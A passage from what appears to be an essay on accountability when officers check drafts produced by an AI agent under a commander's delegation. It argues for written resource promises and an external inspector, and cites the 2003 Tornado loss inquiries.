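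This is a real danger, and a document that lists duties without the means to carry them out makes it worse. The remedy is to put the commander's promises in the same document as the officer's duties. On Friday the officer had 20 drafts and time to check ten. If the delegation had stated that one officer can check ten drafts in half an hour, and that the agent must hold any more until somebody is free, the commander would have been responsible for the surplus. A commander who refused to assign a second officer would have to sign that decision as well as the error rate found in testing.

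The record of what the officer saw helps for the same reason. It can show that the old rate looked current on the screen, which moves attention to the developer and the staff who accepted the display. It can also count against the officer by showing that they ignored a clear warning.

None of this forces an inquiry to examine the decisions of senior leaders. After the Tornado loss in 2003, US Central Command blamed the aircraft's identification equipment, while the British board listed eight contributory factors. Leaders who control an inquiry can still choose a narrow question. It helps if the officer can send copies of the delegation and any refused request for more staff or time to an inspector outside the commander's chain of command before anything goes wrong.
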